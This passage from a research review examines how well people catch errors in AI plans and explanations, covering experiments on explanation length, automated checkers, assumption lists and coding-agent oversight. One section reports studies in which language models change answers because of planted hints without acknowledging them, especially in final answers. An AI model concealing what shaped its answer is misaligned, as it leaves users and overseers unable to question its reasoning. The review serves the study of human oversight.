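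In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) directly varied the length of explanations. They asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions were correct. The answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words), or only a statement of the model's confidence (about 9 words). Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers.

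Long explanations didn't make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a person gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement, and their analysis moderately favours no difference. Both values are very low. One likely reason is that the researchers had the model express high, medium or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so the wording misled people about as often as it helped them. Length worked like the invented explanation A. Shortening the explanations would make people less ready to believe the answers but no better at judging them.

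Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, did measure error detection, and their results suggest that a medium length is best. Twenty-four people judged 15 answers by GPT-5 to questions from a critical thinking test. Seven of the answers had a planted error. The researchers sorted the answers into three groups by length, between 42 and 150 words. The rates below are estimates from their statistical model, and d′ follows from them:

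| Length | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 75.5% | −0.12 |
| Medium | 81.1% | 45.8% | 0.99 |
| Long | 79.5% | 69.3% | 0.32 |

The differences are large, but length may not have caused them. Each question came with an answer of only one length, and the seven wrong answers were spread over three groups, with two or three in each. If the medium group happened to contain an easily spotted error, the table would look the same. The planted errors were also unusual. The researchers changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could notice that the two didn't match. One participant described "a switch at the end".

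An explanation's content probably matters more than its length. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer 27.5 percent of the time if they saw only its prediction, and 47.5 percent of the time if they also read an explanation by a language model. The explanations also raised agreement with the AI's correct answers from 62.5 to 89.2 percent. They clearly helped people tell the AI's correct answers from its mistakes, whereas Bansal and colleagues had found, on the same kind of question, that explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. In another experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations again made people rely more on the AI, largely when it was wrong,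 and accuracy hardly changed.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) provides the best evidence that brevity alone does not solve the problem. In a preregistered experiment, 752 people predicted which job candidates a company would hire, with advice from the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw no reasoning, another saw a brief version with one line of reasoning for the recommendation, and a third saw an extensive version with three. Participants first decided alone and then gave a final answer, and they earned money for each correct decision.

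In the second half of the experiment, participants also learned how well each candidate's personality fitted the job. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this information. Participants then agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time without its reasoning, 81.3 percent with the brief version and 81.7 percent with the extensive one. The extra information improved their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points if they saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with the brief version and 15.0 with the extensive one.

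These losses are small, and the AI's reasoning wasn't necessarily wrong, only uninformed. But people reviewing a plan often know things the AI doesn't. Ana, for example, knows which switch in her home cuts off the Wi-Fi. Reading the AI's reasoning made people in this experiment use such knowledge a little less, and most of the increase in agreement already appeared with the brief version.

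## Explanations that report what a checker found

An assistant could also run a separate check on its plan and tell the user the result. The explanation can then include evidence against the plan, such as a step that will fail. How much this helps depends on whether the check is right and whether the user acts on the result.

### Explanations that contained the right answer

At first sight, the ball-moving experiment of Chen and colleagues shows that a language model can help people judge its plans by explaining them. Each of the 30 participants judged two plans from each of four planners, and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones:

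| Planner | Correct plans | When people gave their verdict | Correct verdicts (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 1 of 2 | Before learning if the plan was correct | 1.52 |
| Language model with explanation | 1 of 2 | After reading the explanation | 1.76 |
| Language model with revision | 1 of 2 | After seeing the revised plan | 1.38 |
| Classical planner | 2 of 2 | Before learning if the plan was correct | 1.76 |

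With explanations, the share of correct verdicts rose from 76 to 88 percent (p = 0.020). GPT-4o wrote only the plans. The researchers made the explanations by hand, although their abstract credits the improvement to explanations "provided by the LLM". All the explanations were true. They confirmed that sound plans met the goal and identified flawed plans as wrong, giving the reason, such as that the robot never moved ball 4 from room 4 to room 1.

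Participants also gave their verdict after reading this explanation, so they already had the right answer, whereas with the language model alone they had to work it out. The experiment therefore doesn't test explanations that a model writes for its own plans. It also can't separate the effect of being told that a plan is wrong from the effect of being told what the fault is, because no participant was told only that the plan was wrong before deciding.

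More surprisingly, people who were shown the right answer didn't reach 100 percent. The published averages fit 29 participants rather than 30, which would mean 44 correct verdicts out of 58 without explanations and 51 with them. The published test statistic is consistent with eight people judging one more plan correctly with explanations, one person judging one fewer, and 20 doing equally well. This is a reconstruction from the summary figures. If it is right, seven verdicts were still wrong with explanations, though copying the explanation would have made all seven correct. Chen and colleagues don't report whether these people accepted flawed plans or rejected sound ones. Some may not have read or believed the explanation.

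The classical planner's score was equally high, but it doesn't show whether people could catch errors, because all the planner's plans were correct. Someone who accepted every plan would have scored 2 out of 2. The actual score of 1.76 means that people rejected about one sound plan in eight.

Reported trust was higher after revision (4.45 out of 7) than with the language model alone (3.85), but the difference was not statistically significant. Nor is it evidence of better plans, because the same model wrote the revised plan, which was no more certain to be correct. Chen and colleagues suspect that some people assumed a revision would fix any errors and so looked less carefully.

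### Two explanations of Ana's plan

For Ana's plan, an explanation like the ones in this experiment might be:

> This plan is wrong. Step 4 needs the home Wi-Fi, but step 3 turns off the electricity, so you will not be able to unlock the door from your phone.

A fluent justification of the same plan might be:

> Turning off the electricity keeps the technician safe, and unlocking the door from your phone means that you don't have to miss work.

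The two are about equally long and easy to read, but only the first gives Ana a reason to reject the plan. It names the steps that clash, so she can compare them herself, and she could object if her router ran on a battery. A bare "this plan is wrong" would be harder to check, so Fok and Weld's theory predicts that it would help less whenever the checker can make mistakes.

A program with a formal description of the task could write the first explanation by checking that each step's preconditions hold.

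A report that a plan is correct can mislead users when the checker's description is incomplete. In the ball-moving puzzles, the description covered everything that could go wrong, so "correct" always meant that the plan would work. But suppose Ana's program has information about her home and none about the manufacturer. After deleting step 3, she could get a report that the plan is correct and might well stop looking for errors, even though the other two remain.

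*VeriPlan* (2025) adds this kind of check to a language-model planner for ordinary users. It uses templates for rules about time and order, and a model checker (a program that tests whether a formal model obeys such rules). Its user study had 12 participants, too few to estimate how many flawed plans people would still accept.

### A solver's findings in a language model's words

A planning program can also work out which of a user's goals conflict and give the conflict as the reason a plan leaves a goal out. In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people. They used three tasks, with 100 participants each: planning a parent's busy afternoon, deliveries with limited fuel, and the work of a Mars rover. Each goal was worth points, and no plan could achieve every goal. Participants chose some goals, the planner looked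 for a plan that met them, and participants then adjusted their choice. They had up to 30 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £2.50 for a high score.

Half the participants could also ask why a plan missed a goal or why no plan existed. If someone asked why they couldn't go shopping before sports, the answer might be that their child would then miss music school. Fixed templates turned the planner's findings into sentences.

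People who could ask questions scored significantly higher throughout the parent's afternoon task and from about the 15th minute of the delivery task. They were slightly ahead for most of the rover task, but the difference was not significant. Yet people rated the explanations about equally helpful in all three tasks, at around 6 out of 7.

The comparison probably favours the explanations somewhat, because the researchers excluded people who had access to explanations but never asked a question, and they had no equivalent way to exclude unengaged people from the other group. In *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier version with 40 people per task, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues report that for the delivery task they removed 9 of the 29 new participants who had explanations, but only 2 of the 22 who didn't.

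The earlier version also shows that a correct finding can be worded confusingly. If no plan existed, the answer could be that the user cannot take a friend to the sports centre, a child to music school and grandma to the supermarket. The intended meaning is that any two of the trips are possible but not all three, though the sentence can also be read to mean that none of them is possible. Three participants were unsure whether a conflict ruled out one of the other goals or all of them.

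Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the templates with a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and compared the two on a harder version of the parent's afternoon, with 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and a best possible score of 27 points. To reach that score, people had to give up having a drink with friends, one of the most valuable goals. The 66 participants with the language model could ask questions in their own words or choose suggested ones. The other 65 chose questions from a fixed list and read template answers. Participants had 15 minutes and could earn up to £5 extra.

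The language-model group scored 20.8 points on average and the template group 20.5, which is not a significant difference. Ten people in the language-model group and nine in the template group found the best solution. The language-model group still gave significantly higher ratings on the two questions about how much the explanations had helped.

Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no such link in the template group. The researchers take this as a sign that engaging with the conversational system helps. It's also possible that more motivated people both asked more and scored higher, though it isn't obvious why that would happen in only one group.

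Both experiments measured how well people traded one goal against another, not whether they caught errors. The planner guaranteed that every plan met the chosen goals, and Fouilhé and colleagues' participants saw only lists of the goals that each plan met or missed, not the plans themselves. Trading off goals well is relevant to choosing between plans, but a person could do it perfectly and still approve every flawed plan she saw.

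The system's design is more informative about flawed explanations. GPT-4.1-mini can introduce an error at two points: before the solver runs, when the model interprets the question, and after the solver has worked correctly. Fouilhé and colleagues reviewed 100 questions and found that the model had classified 91 correctly. Many of the failures were harmless requests for clarification. In others, the model treated a new question as a follow-up and answered it without consulting the solver. The user would then see an answer the solver hadn't computed, in the same chat and tone as the computed ones.

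The system's one safeguard against misinterpretation is to display its interpretation of the question before giving a computed answer, so a user who asked about dinner can see if the answer is about lunch.

The second opportunity for error comes in turning the solver's findings into a sentence. A long list of conflicts has to be summarised, and the summary can leave out the conflict that matters or make "not all three" sound like "none". Fouilhé and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened because they considered the correctness of summaries beyond the scope of their study. This gap is unfortunate because the argument for this design is that the explanation is true.

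### When the checker makes mistakes

Chen and colleagues' handmade explanations were never wrong, but an automatic checker for ordinary text often will be. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, a different team from the one behind the ball-moving experiment, built such a checker for reasoning traces. Their system, ReasonDiag, works in four stages:

1. It splits the trace into sentences and picks out those that make a checkable claim.
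2. For each of these, it identifies the earlier sentences that the claim depends on.
3. It searches the web for evidence for or against factual claims.
4. It translates each claim and its premises into formal logic, and a solver tests whether the claim follows.

In one of their examples, a trace calculates the number of years between the Hubble telescope's launch and 2025. It gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The web search can catch the wrong year. The subtraction is reasonable given that year, but the display marks it as depending on an error.

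The solver's test is exact, but a language model translates the claim, so the result is only as reliable as the translation. The researchers also made the system deliberately strict. It flags a factual claim if the search finds conflicting evidence or none at all, and it flags a logical step that relies on an unstated assumption.

They tested ReasonDiag on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, which human annotators had labelled. Averaged over the traces, ReasonDiag caught 80 percent of the errors, but only 31 percent of its flags were right. GPT-5 alone, asked whether each sentence was wrong, caught 66 percent of the errors, and 43 percent of its flags were right.

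Suppose that 10 of 100 checkable sentences are wrong. With those averages, ReasonDiag would flag 8 of the wrong sentences and about 18 of the 90 sound ones. GPT-5 alone would flag 6 or 7 of the wrong ones and about 9 of the sound ones. Discrimination, measured by d′, would be about 1.7 for both. ReasonDiag would flag sentences more readily but would be no better at telling wrong ones from sound ones. If 20 sentences were wrong, GPT-5 alone would discriminate better. These are rough estimates, since they treat averages over 13 very different traces as typical.

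#### One false flag can spread

False flags often came in long runs. One trace correctly claimed that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers (sums of the form 1 + 2 + ... + n), and relied on that claim in later steps. For example, 4 + 5 + 6 is the sum of 1 through 6 minus the sum of 1 through 3, or 21 − 6. The web search found a similar but not equivalent claim, which the system mistook for a refutation, and it then flagged 18 steps in a row. Across all the traces, 44 percent of the false flags had spread from an earlier mistake in this way.

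Chen, Sritharan and colleagues argue that false flags do less harm than missed errors, because users can trace a run of flags back to one step and check it. This is reasonable if users check, but most of Kim and colleagues' participants never even opened a source link. Someone who doesn't check may reject a sound answer because of a false flag, or get used to false flags and ignore a true one.

A checker that misses an error may be worse than no checker. ReasonDiag colours a step green if it finds nothing wrong, so a step with a missed error looks the same as one that has passed. On average, it would miss a fifth of the errors.

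#### What users did with the flags

Sixteen people from a university, most of them almost daily users of reasoning models, tried the system in 50-minute sessions. Each examined two traces with errors. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated it on average 6.25 for locating wrong steps, 6.06 for diagnosing errors and 6.00 for judging whether an answer was correct.

One of the two traces was for a digit puzzle and had 97 steps. A mathematics student started at the final answer, which the display marked as depending on an error, and followed the red lines back to the original error. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands but then hadn't reduced the thousands digit. The other trace was about a baseball statistic. A machine learning student noticed that the model first wrote that it was unsure of a figure and later treated it as a fact without any new evidence, which shows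 that hedges in a trace can disappear before the user reaches the answer.

These cases show that the display can lead a motivated user to a real error, which is useful when few people would read the full trace, but they don't show how often this happens. The researchers conclude that the system helps compared with reading plain text, but no participant was given only plain text, and the researchers didn't report how many errors participants found or how many false flags participants believed. Both traces contained errors, so a participant who trusted every flag would have been unlikely to misjudge the trace as a whole.

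Participants could diagnose factual errors immediately when they saw the web evidence. Logical errors took longer, and one participant said that finding the cause still required a "fair amount of reasoning". This fits Fok and Weld's account, because a flag shows the user where to look but doesn't always make the step easier to check.

#### From reasoning traces to plans

A flag on a trace is also a less direct warning than a flag on a plan, because models sometimes correct a mistake later in the trace and ReasonDiag is meant to flag the original mistake anyway. A trace can therefore contain several real errors and still lead to a good plan. Users also may not have the full trace. According to a survey by Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, the chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only summaries in March 2026. ReasonDiag can check a summary, but in less detail.

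If a similar checker examined plans directly and falsely flagged 20 percent of correct steps, as in the calculation above, about two thirds of sound five-step plans would get at least one false flag (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). This assumes that the flags are independent. Since they tend to come in runs, the true share would be lower, but users would still see warnings on many sound plans.

For Ana, the web search would be the most useful part. It would probably find no evidence of the manufacturer's online diagnosis service, so the system would flag the step that uses it. The system might also flag the phone-operated lock, because a web search can't confirm that Ana has one. The receipt is again the hardest case, because the plan doesn't mention it and a search would have no claim to check. The checker could raise it only indirectly, by flagging that booking a visit doesn't guarantee a free repair.

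## Stating requirements and assumptions

A missing step is hard to catch because there is nothing on the page to check. An assistant could change that by listing what it took for granted wherever the user's request left something open. Below Ana's plan, it might write:

- The manufacturer has an online service that identifies the failed part.
- The lock will be connected to the Wi-Fi at 10:00 on Thursday.
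- The manufacturer asks for nothing except a booking before a free visit.

All three assumptions are false, and Ana can now test each of them. She can search for the service, and she knows which switch cuts off the Wi-Fi. Stating the last assumption helps most, because it gives her a claim about the missing receipt to compare with the warranty terms, which she would otherwise have had no reason to open.

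An assistant can also list requirements, the conditions the result has to meet. Ana's repair has to be free, happen on Thursday and not require her to be at home. Requirements mostly come from the user, so the assistant can write them down before it starts. Assumptions fill gaps in what the user said, and many only come up as the assistant works. Unlike a checker's verdict, a list of assumptions doesn't show whether the plan works, so Ana still has to judge the plan herself.

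*AssumptionMiner* (2026), which describes a tool for AI-written code, distinguishes between a model asking the user what she meant by an ambiguous request and a model answering the request and stating its assumptions. Asking only works if someone knows in advance what is unclear. When a model lists its assumptions, it does so afterwards and reports choices it has already made.

### Errors that users missed in an agent's record

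*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three 12-person studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser for the user. Magentic-UI shows its plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

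In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the agent's plans, take over the browser and try again. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final results were wrong this often:

- **Adding a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant order:** 1 of 9 attempts.
- **Listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe site:** 5 of 10 attempts.
- **Working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium:** 10 of 12 attempts.

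In the one failed pizza order, the agent's record showed three items added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

The aquarium task shows why stated assumptions might help. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although residents could get different prices. Two people noticed that assumption, one because Magentic-UI mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

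Three of these ten wrong results came from people who had noticed that the price was an estimate. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed this disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. A list of assumptions would have shown the others that they had to decide which price to use, but it wouldn't have given them the missing price.

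### A flowchart, a summary with citations and a specification

The second study compared three ways of condensing the agent's record. The flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. The citation design was a short text about the answer and how the agent had reached it, with links to screenshots. The specification was a checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum membership wouldn't bring guests.

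Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged nine finished tasks, three with each design. Two of the three answers in each set were wrong. People could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or say they had too little information to confirm it. The researchers counted that last response as right for some tasks. The full record was always available.

| | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | All right verdicts | Average time |
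|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 57% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 77% | 525 s |

The percentages for wrong answers fit 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. The gap between the flowchart and the specification is about 1.8 standard errors if the judgements are treated as independent. More importantly, each design was used with different tasks, so the specification's result could be due to the two wrong answers in its set being easier to spot. People also spent over two minutes longer per task with the specification and went back to the full record more often, so the extra effort may have helped them as much as the list did.

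Participants' comments on their mistakes are more informative than the rates. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable or logical. A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows that the agent visited a sensible website but not that it misread the page, and a flowchart of Ana's plan would look sensible too.

Several participants praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. One liked that the specification showed what the agent could not find, whereas the other two designs suggested confidence where there "really wasn't any". Others found the specification hard to follow because it separated the facts from the steps that produced them.

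### An interface that lists requirements and assumptions

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full record. The new interface contained:

- the task and the agent's answer
- the agent's record, with the relevant passages highlighted in the text and on the screenshots, and with links to the websites
- a short summary of how the agent had reached the answer
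- the requirements, each with a brief explanation and a green tick (met), a yellow question mark (unknown) or a red cross (contradicted)
- the assumptions, each with a brief explanation
- icons next to each requirement and assumption that led to the evidence in the record
- a count of the assumptions and of each kind of requirement

The comparison interface showed the same record and answer and linked the agent's steps to the screenshots, but it had none of the additions. Both interfaces had a magnifier for the screenshots.

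Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with each interface, two with correct answers and two with wrong ones. They had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely. The agent ran on GPT-5, but the researchers wrote the lists by hand, following the agent's record even where it was wrong. A requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met therefore got a green tick.

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, divided by the spread of the data and adjusted for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

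| | Ordinary record | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all verdicts | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence (1–7), all verdicts | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when people caught an error | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
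| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when people accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, though the interval for this difference includes zero. Accuracy rose by only four percentage points, or two more correct verdicts out of 48.

Even those two came from accepting correct answers rather than catching errors. In counts reconstructed from the published averages, people accepted 22 of 24 correct answers with the ordinary record and all 24 with the new interface. They accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either, a false acceptance rate of 46 percent. The reconstructed counts reproduce every accuracy and confidence average in the table.

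With 12 people, the experiment can rule out a very large benefit from the lists, but not one that would make them well worth having. The interval for their effect on accuracy runs from roughly 12 percentage points worse to 22 points better. For the false acceptance rate, the data are compatible with a difference of nearly 30 points in either direction.

The confidence figures are more worrying. With the ordinary record, people who accepted an answer were much surer when it was correct (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64). With the new interface, they were about equally sure either way (4.71 and 4.82). If that pattern is real, the lists left people unable to rely on their own doubts to decide which answers to check again. But the interval for the increase in confidence after a missed error only just excludes zero, and it rests on 11 judgements per interface.

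Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed. One participant said a tick makes the system look completely confident. Another accepted an answer because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, the same reasoning that misled people in the second study. The experiment can't separate the effect of the ticks from that of the assumptions, highlights or links, because participants saw either all of these additions or none.

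The study may also understate how useful the assumptions are. The tasks came from a benchmark with one accepted answer each, and that answer usually rested on the easiest assumption. Three participants disagreed with some of the listed assumptions and would have changed them in real life, but disagreeing didn't help them give the right verdict. Several participants expected the assumptions to be more useful in everyday work than they were in the study.

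Participants also reviewed finished tasks, not plans awaiting approval, so they could compare a requirement with a screenshot of what the agent had found. On Monday, Ana has no such evidence for what will happen on Thursday. A list written with a plan would also be less complete, since the agent guessed the child's price only after failing to find it. But Ana would see the assumptions while she could still change the plan.

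### Editable assumptions in data analysis

An earlier experiment gave people more control over the assumptions. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, asked 18 people who regularly analysed data to use three systems, all running on GPT-4 Turbo:

- **Conversational:** the system listed its assumptions and actions as fixed bullet points, then wrote and ran code for the whole task.
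- **Phasewise:** the system showed editable assumptions about the data and the desired output, then an editable plan, and then the code.
- **Stepwise:** the system worked on one step at a time and showed editable assumptions before writing the code for each step.

Each person did two tasks with each system. The researchers had adjusted the tasks and data so that the AI always failed without help. For example, when asked for the best-rated Nivea products, it didn't account for the data listing Nivea under several sub-brands, and it didn't clean up the ratings. Participants knew their job was to find and fix such mistakes. When they declared a task finished, an experimenter checked the result and gave a hint if an error remained.

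In 31 of the 108 tasks, participants declared success too early. They needed 13 hints with the conversational system, 10 with the phasewise one and 8 with the stepwise one. The difference was in the hoped-for direction but not significant (p = 0.61). Participants still felt significantly more in control with the two editable systems and found it easier to verify the results. As in the Magentic-UI experiment, the display had a clearer effect on how people felt about their checking than on how well they checked.

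The experiment compared fixed assumptions with editable ones. All three systems stated their assumptions, so this result does not show whether stating them makes a difference. One participant said that with the fixed list, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical", which suggests that being able to change an assumption can be a reason to read it. But some participants avoided editing early assumptions because the system would then discard their later changes.

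### Asking the user first

If the assistant asked Ana about the gaps in her request before planning, it would have less to assume, but being asked can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people and everyday requests such as choosing a flat or getting a smart lock installed. Each scenario had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with an open preference. For instance, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to do it themselves or have someone else do it.

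Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before they saw a response, while the other half saw the response straight away. Everyone went through three scenarios, one with a correct response and two with responses that each broke one of the requirements. Participants could find each error by comparing the response with the written brief.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the responses, wrote fewer follow-up requests and accepted more responses unchanged, including flawed ones. Their general trust in the assistant didn't change, so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown the effect.

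Some of this may have been sensible, because the questions let the assistant tailor its responses, which gave people less reason to ask for changes. But a tailored response that breaks a requirement is still flawed. People were also more likely to accept a violation in a part of the task that the assistant had asked about than in a part it hadn't. If the assistant had asked Ana whether she would rather open the door by phone or leave a key with a neighbour, she would see her choice in the plan and might be less likely to notice that the lock had no Wi-Fi.

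The questions in this experiment were about preferences, which the errors did not involve. A question such as "Have you uploaded your receipt?" would instead show Ana that the receipt matters. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming assistant that asks questions closer to this kind. In its example, a programmer is building a website for reviewing research papers. The assistant asks whether to hide reviewers' names from authors, which reminds him that he also wants to hide authors' names from reviewers. An ordinary plan would have included the first decision somewhere in a long document, and he would probably have approved it without thinking of the second.

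The assistant, Aporia, also keeps the answers in an editable list and writes tests for each one. When 14 programmers used both Aporia and an ordinary planning agent, their understanding of the program matched the code more closely with Aporia. However, the study didn't measure whether people rejected flawed plans, and it can't separate the effect of the questions from the effects of the list and the tests.

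### Assumptions that never reach the list

A list of assumptions can reveal an error only if it includes the mistaken assumption. A model might leave that assumption out even though it affected the plan. Suppose Ana mentions that her neighbour got a free repair without any paperwork. The assistant could drop the receipt for that reason and never mention the neighbour in its explanation.

Researchers test for this by adding hints to questions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the suggested answer, Young checked whether it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning trace.

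Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of 10,276 such cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and had little to do with their size. Models acknowledged the hint about their own earlier answer 35.5 percent of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9 percent of the time, and hints that came from improper access to the answer key 79.4 percent of the time.

These rates depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same traces gave 82.6 percent overall. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which Young used as the model for the test, found much lower rates: 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. Young got 74.8 percent for R1 and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. In both studies, models often didn't mention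 what changed their answer.

The problem looks worse in the model's final text, which is what Ana would normally read. A simple keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. A more ordinary explanation is that the models were told to select one answer, not to list what had influenced them. Asking directly for assumptions might bring out more, but this experiment didn't test that.

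*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also gave misleading reasoning when answering ordinary questions without planted hints. They justified biased answers without revealing the bias or took illogical shortcuts. Models trained to reason at length did this less often.

Some researchers dispute what counts as unfaithful reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, so a test that looks only for the hint may be too strict. This dispute matters less for Ana than for understanding models. If the plan depends on her neighbour's story and the list doesn't include it, she can't question the story, however faithful the rest of the reasoning is.

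Even a completely faithful list could omit the receipt, because the assistant may never have considered whether the manufacturer wants one. The list under Ana's plan was more helpful because it included the assumption that the manufacturer "asks for nothing except a booking". The assistant must have considered that the manufacturer might ask for something else before writing this.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, show how this happens when an agent looks things up. If a search returns the same result whether one or two customers match a name, the agent cannot notice the ambiguity, so it will act without asking equally often in both cases. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the search returned that customer first, the agent changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. A search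 that also checked the street, which the user knew, largely solved the problem.

So the remedy may be to give the assistant better information rather than ask it for a longer list. If the manufacturer's booking page shows available appointments but no conditions, the assistant could truthfully report everything it assumed and still not mention the receipt. It can add the missing step if the page also shows the conditions.

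The user may not notice the gap either. One participant in the second Magentic-UI study wrongly accepted an answer because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". But two people in the third study suspected that something was missing when they saw few or no assumptions listed.

### Long lists

An assistant could avoid omissions by listing everything it can think of. For Ana's plan, that might include:

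- The technician can find the address.
- Ana's phone will be charged.
- The washing machine is still where it was.
- The manufacturer asks for nothing except a booking.
- No public holiday falls on Thursday.
- The technician will close the door on the way out.

The fourth assumption is the one that matters, but it is easy to miss among the others. Participants in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiment felt significantly more overwhelmed by the phasewise system, which showed the most information at once, than by the conversational one. One complained that some of the assumptions were irrelevant to the task. In the third Magentic-UI study, a participant expected to check only some of a long list of requirements but still be glad to have it. A list used this way is likely to give false reassurance.

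Limiting the number helps only if the assistant picks the right ones. Kasibatla and colleagues found in pilot tests that too many questions at once overwhelmed people, and settled on showing five at a time. A participant in the second Magentic-UI study suggested putting the most important assumptions first. Importance could reasonably be judged by how likely an assumption is to be false and whether the plan would fail if it were. By that standard, the manufacturer's conditions belong above the phone's battery. But a model that could reliably rank its assumptions this way could already identify many of its plan's weak points, and could look up the conditions itself.

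### Assumptions that the user can't judge

Users may miss a plan error even when a short list includes the right assumption. In a pilot study by Zheng and colleagues, 21 people each saw one response that broke a requirement in the brief and one that contradicted its linked source. Six people identified the broken requirement, and only one identified the factual error. People could find both errors by rereading the brief and opening the link, but checking the fact took more work.

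The assumptions in Ana's list differ in the same way. She can judge the one about the Wi-Fi from what she knows about her home. To judge the one about the manufacturer, she has to check the warranty terms, which she may not bother to do. Fok and Weld's account suggests that the assistant should reduce that work, for example by quoting the relevant condition next to the assumption. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiment, the phasewise system displayed a summary of the data alongside its assumptions, so one participant quickly spotted that some television dramas had the genre "Unknown" and corrected the assumption at once.

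Some assumptions are harder to support with evidence. A participant in the third Magentic-UI study said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. The assumption "The manufacturer asks for nothing except a booking" depends on a complete search. A single page that mentions receipts would refute it, but a page that doesn't mention them is weak evidence for it, because the rule could be on another page. "I found no conditions on the booking page and did not check the warranty terms" would be more useful to Ana, because she would know which document to open.

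## Developers who review a coding agent's plan instead of its work

A programmer who works with a coding agent may approve plans several times a day, while Ana approves a plan for a washing machine repair once in several years. The agent can edit a project's files and run commands, and it often proposes a plan before it starts. The programmer can question the plan, approve it, and review the code afterwards.

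For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they cover older agents than today's.

The developers put a lot of work into plans. They told the agent which approach to take, asked it why it wanted two classes instead of one, and broke large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, they used four shortcuts:

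- They treated the plan as a faithful stand-in for what the agent had done.
- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They glanced over the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes, and expected any problem to stand out.
- They trusted the agent in areas that they didn't know themselves.
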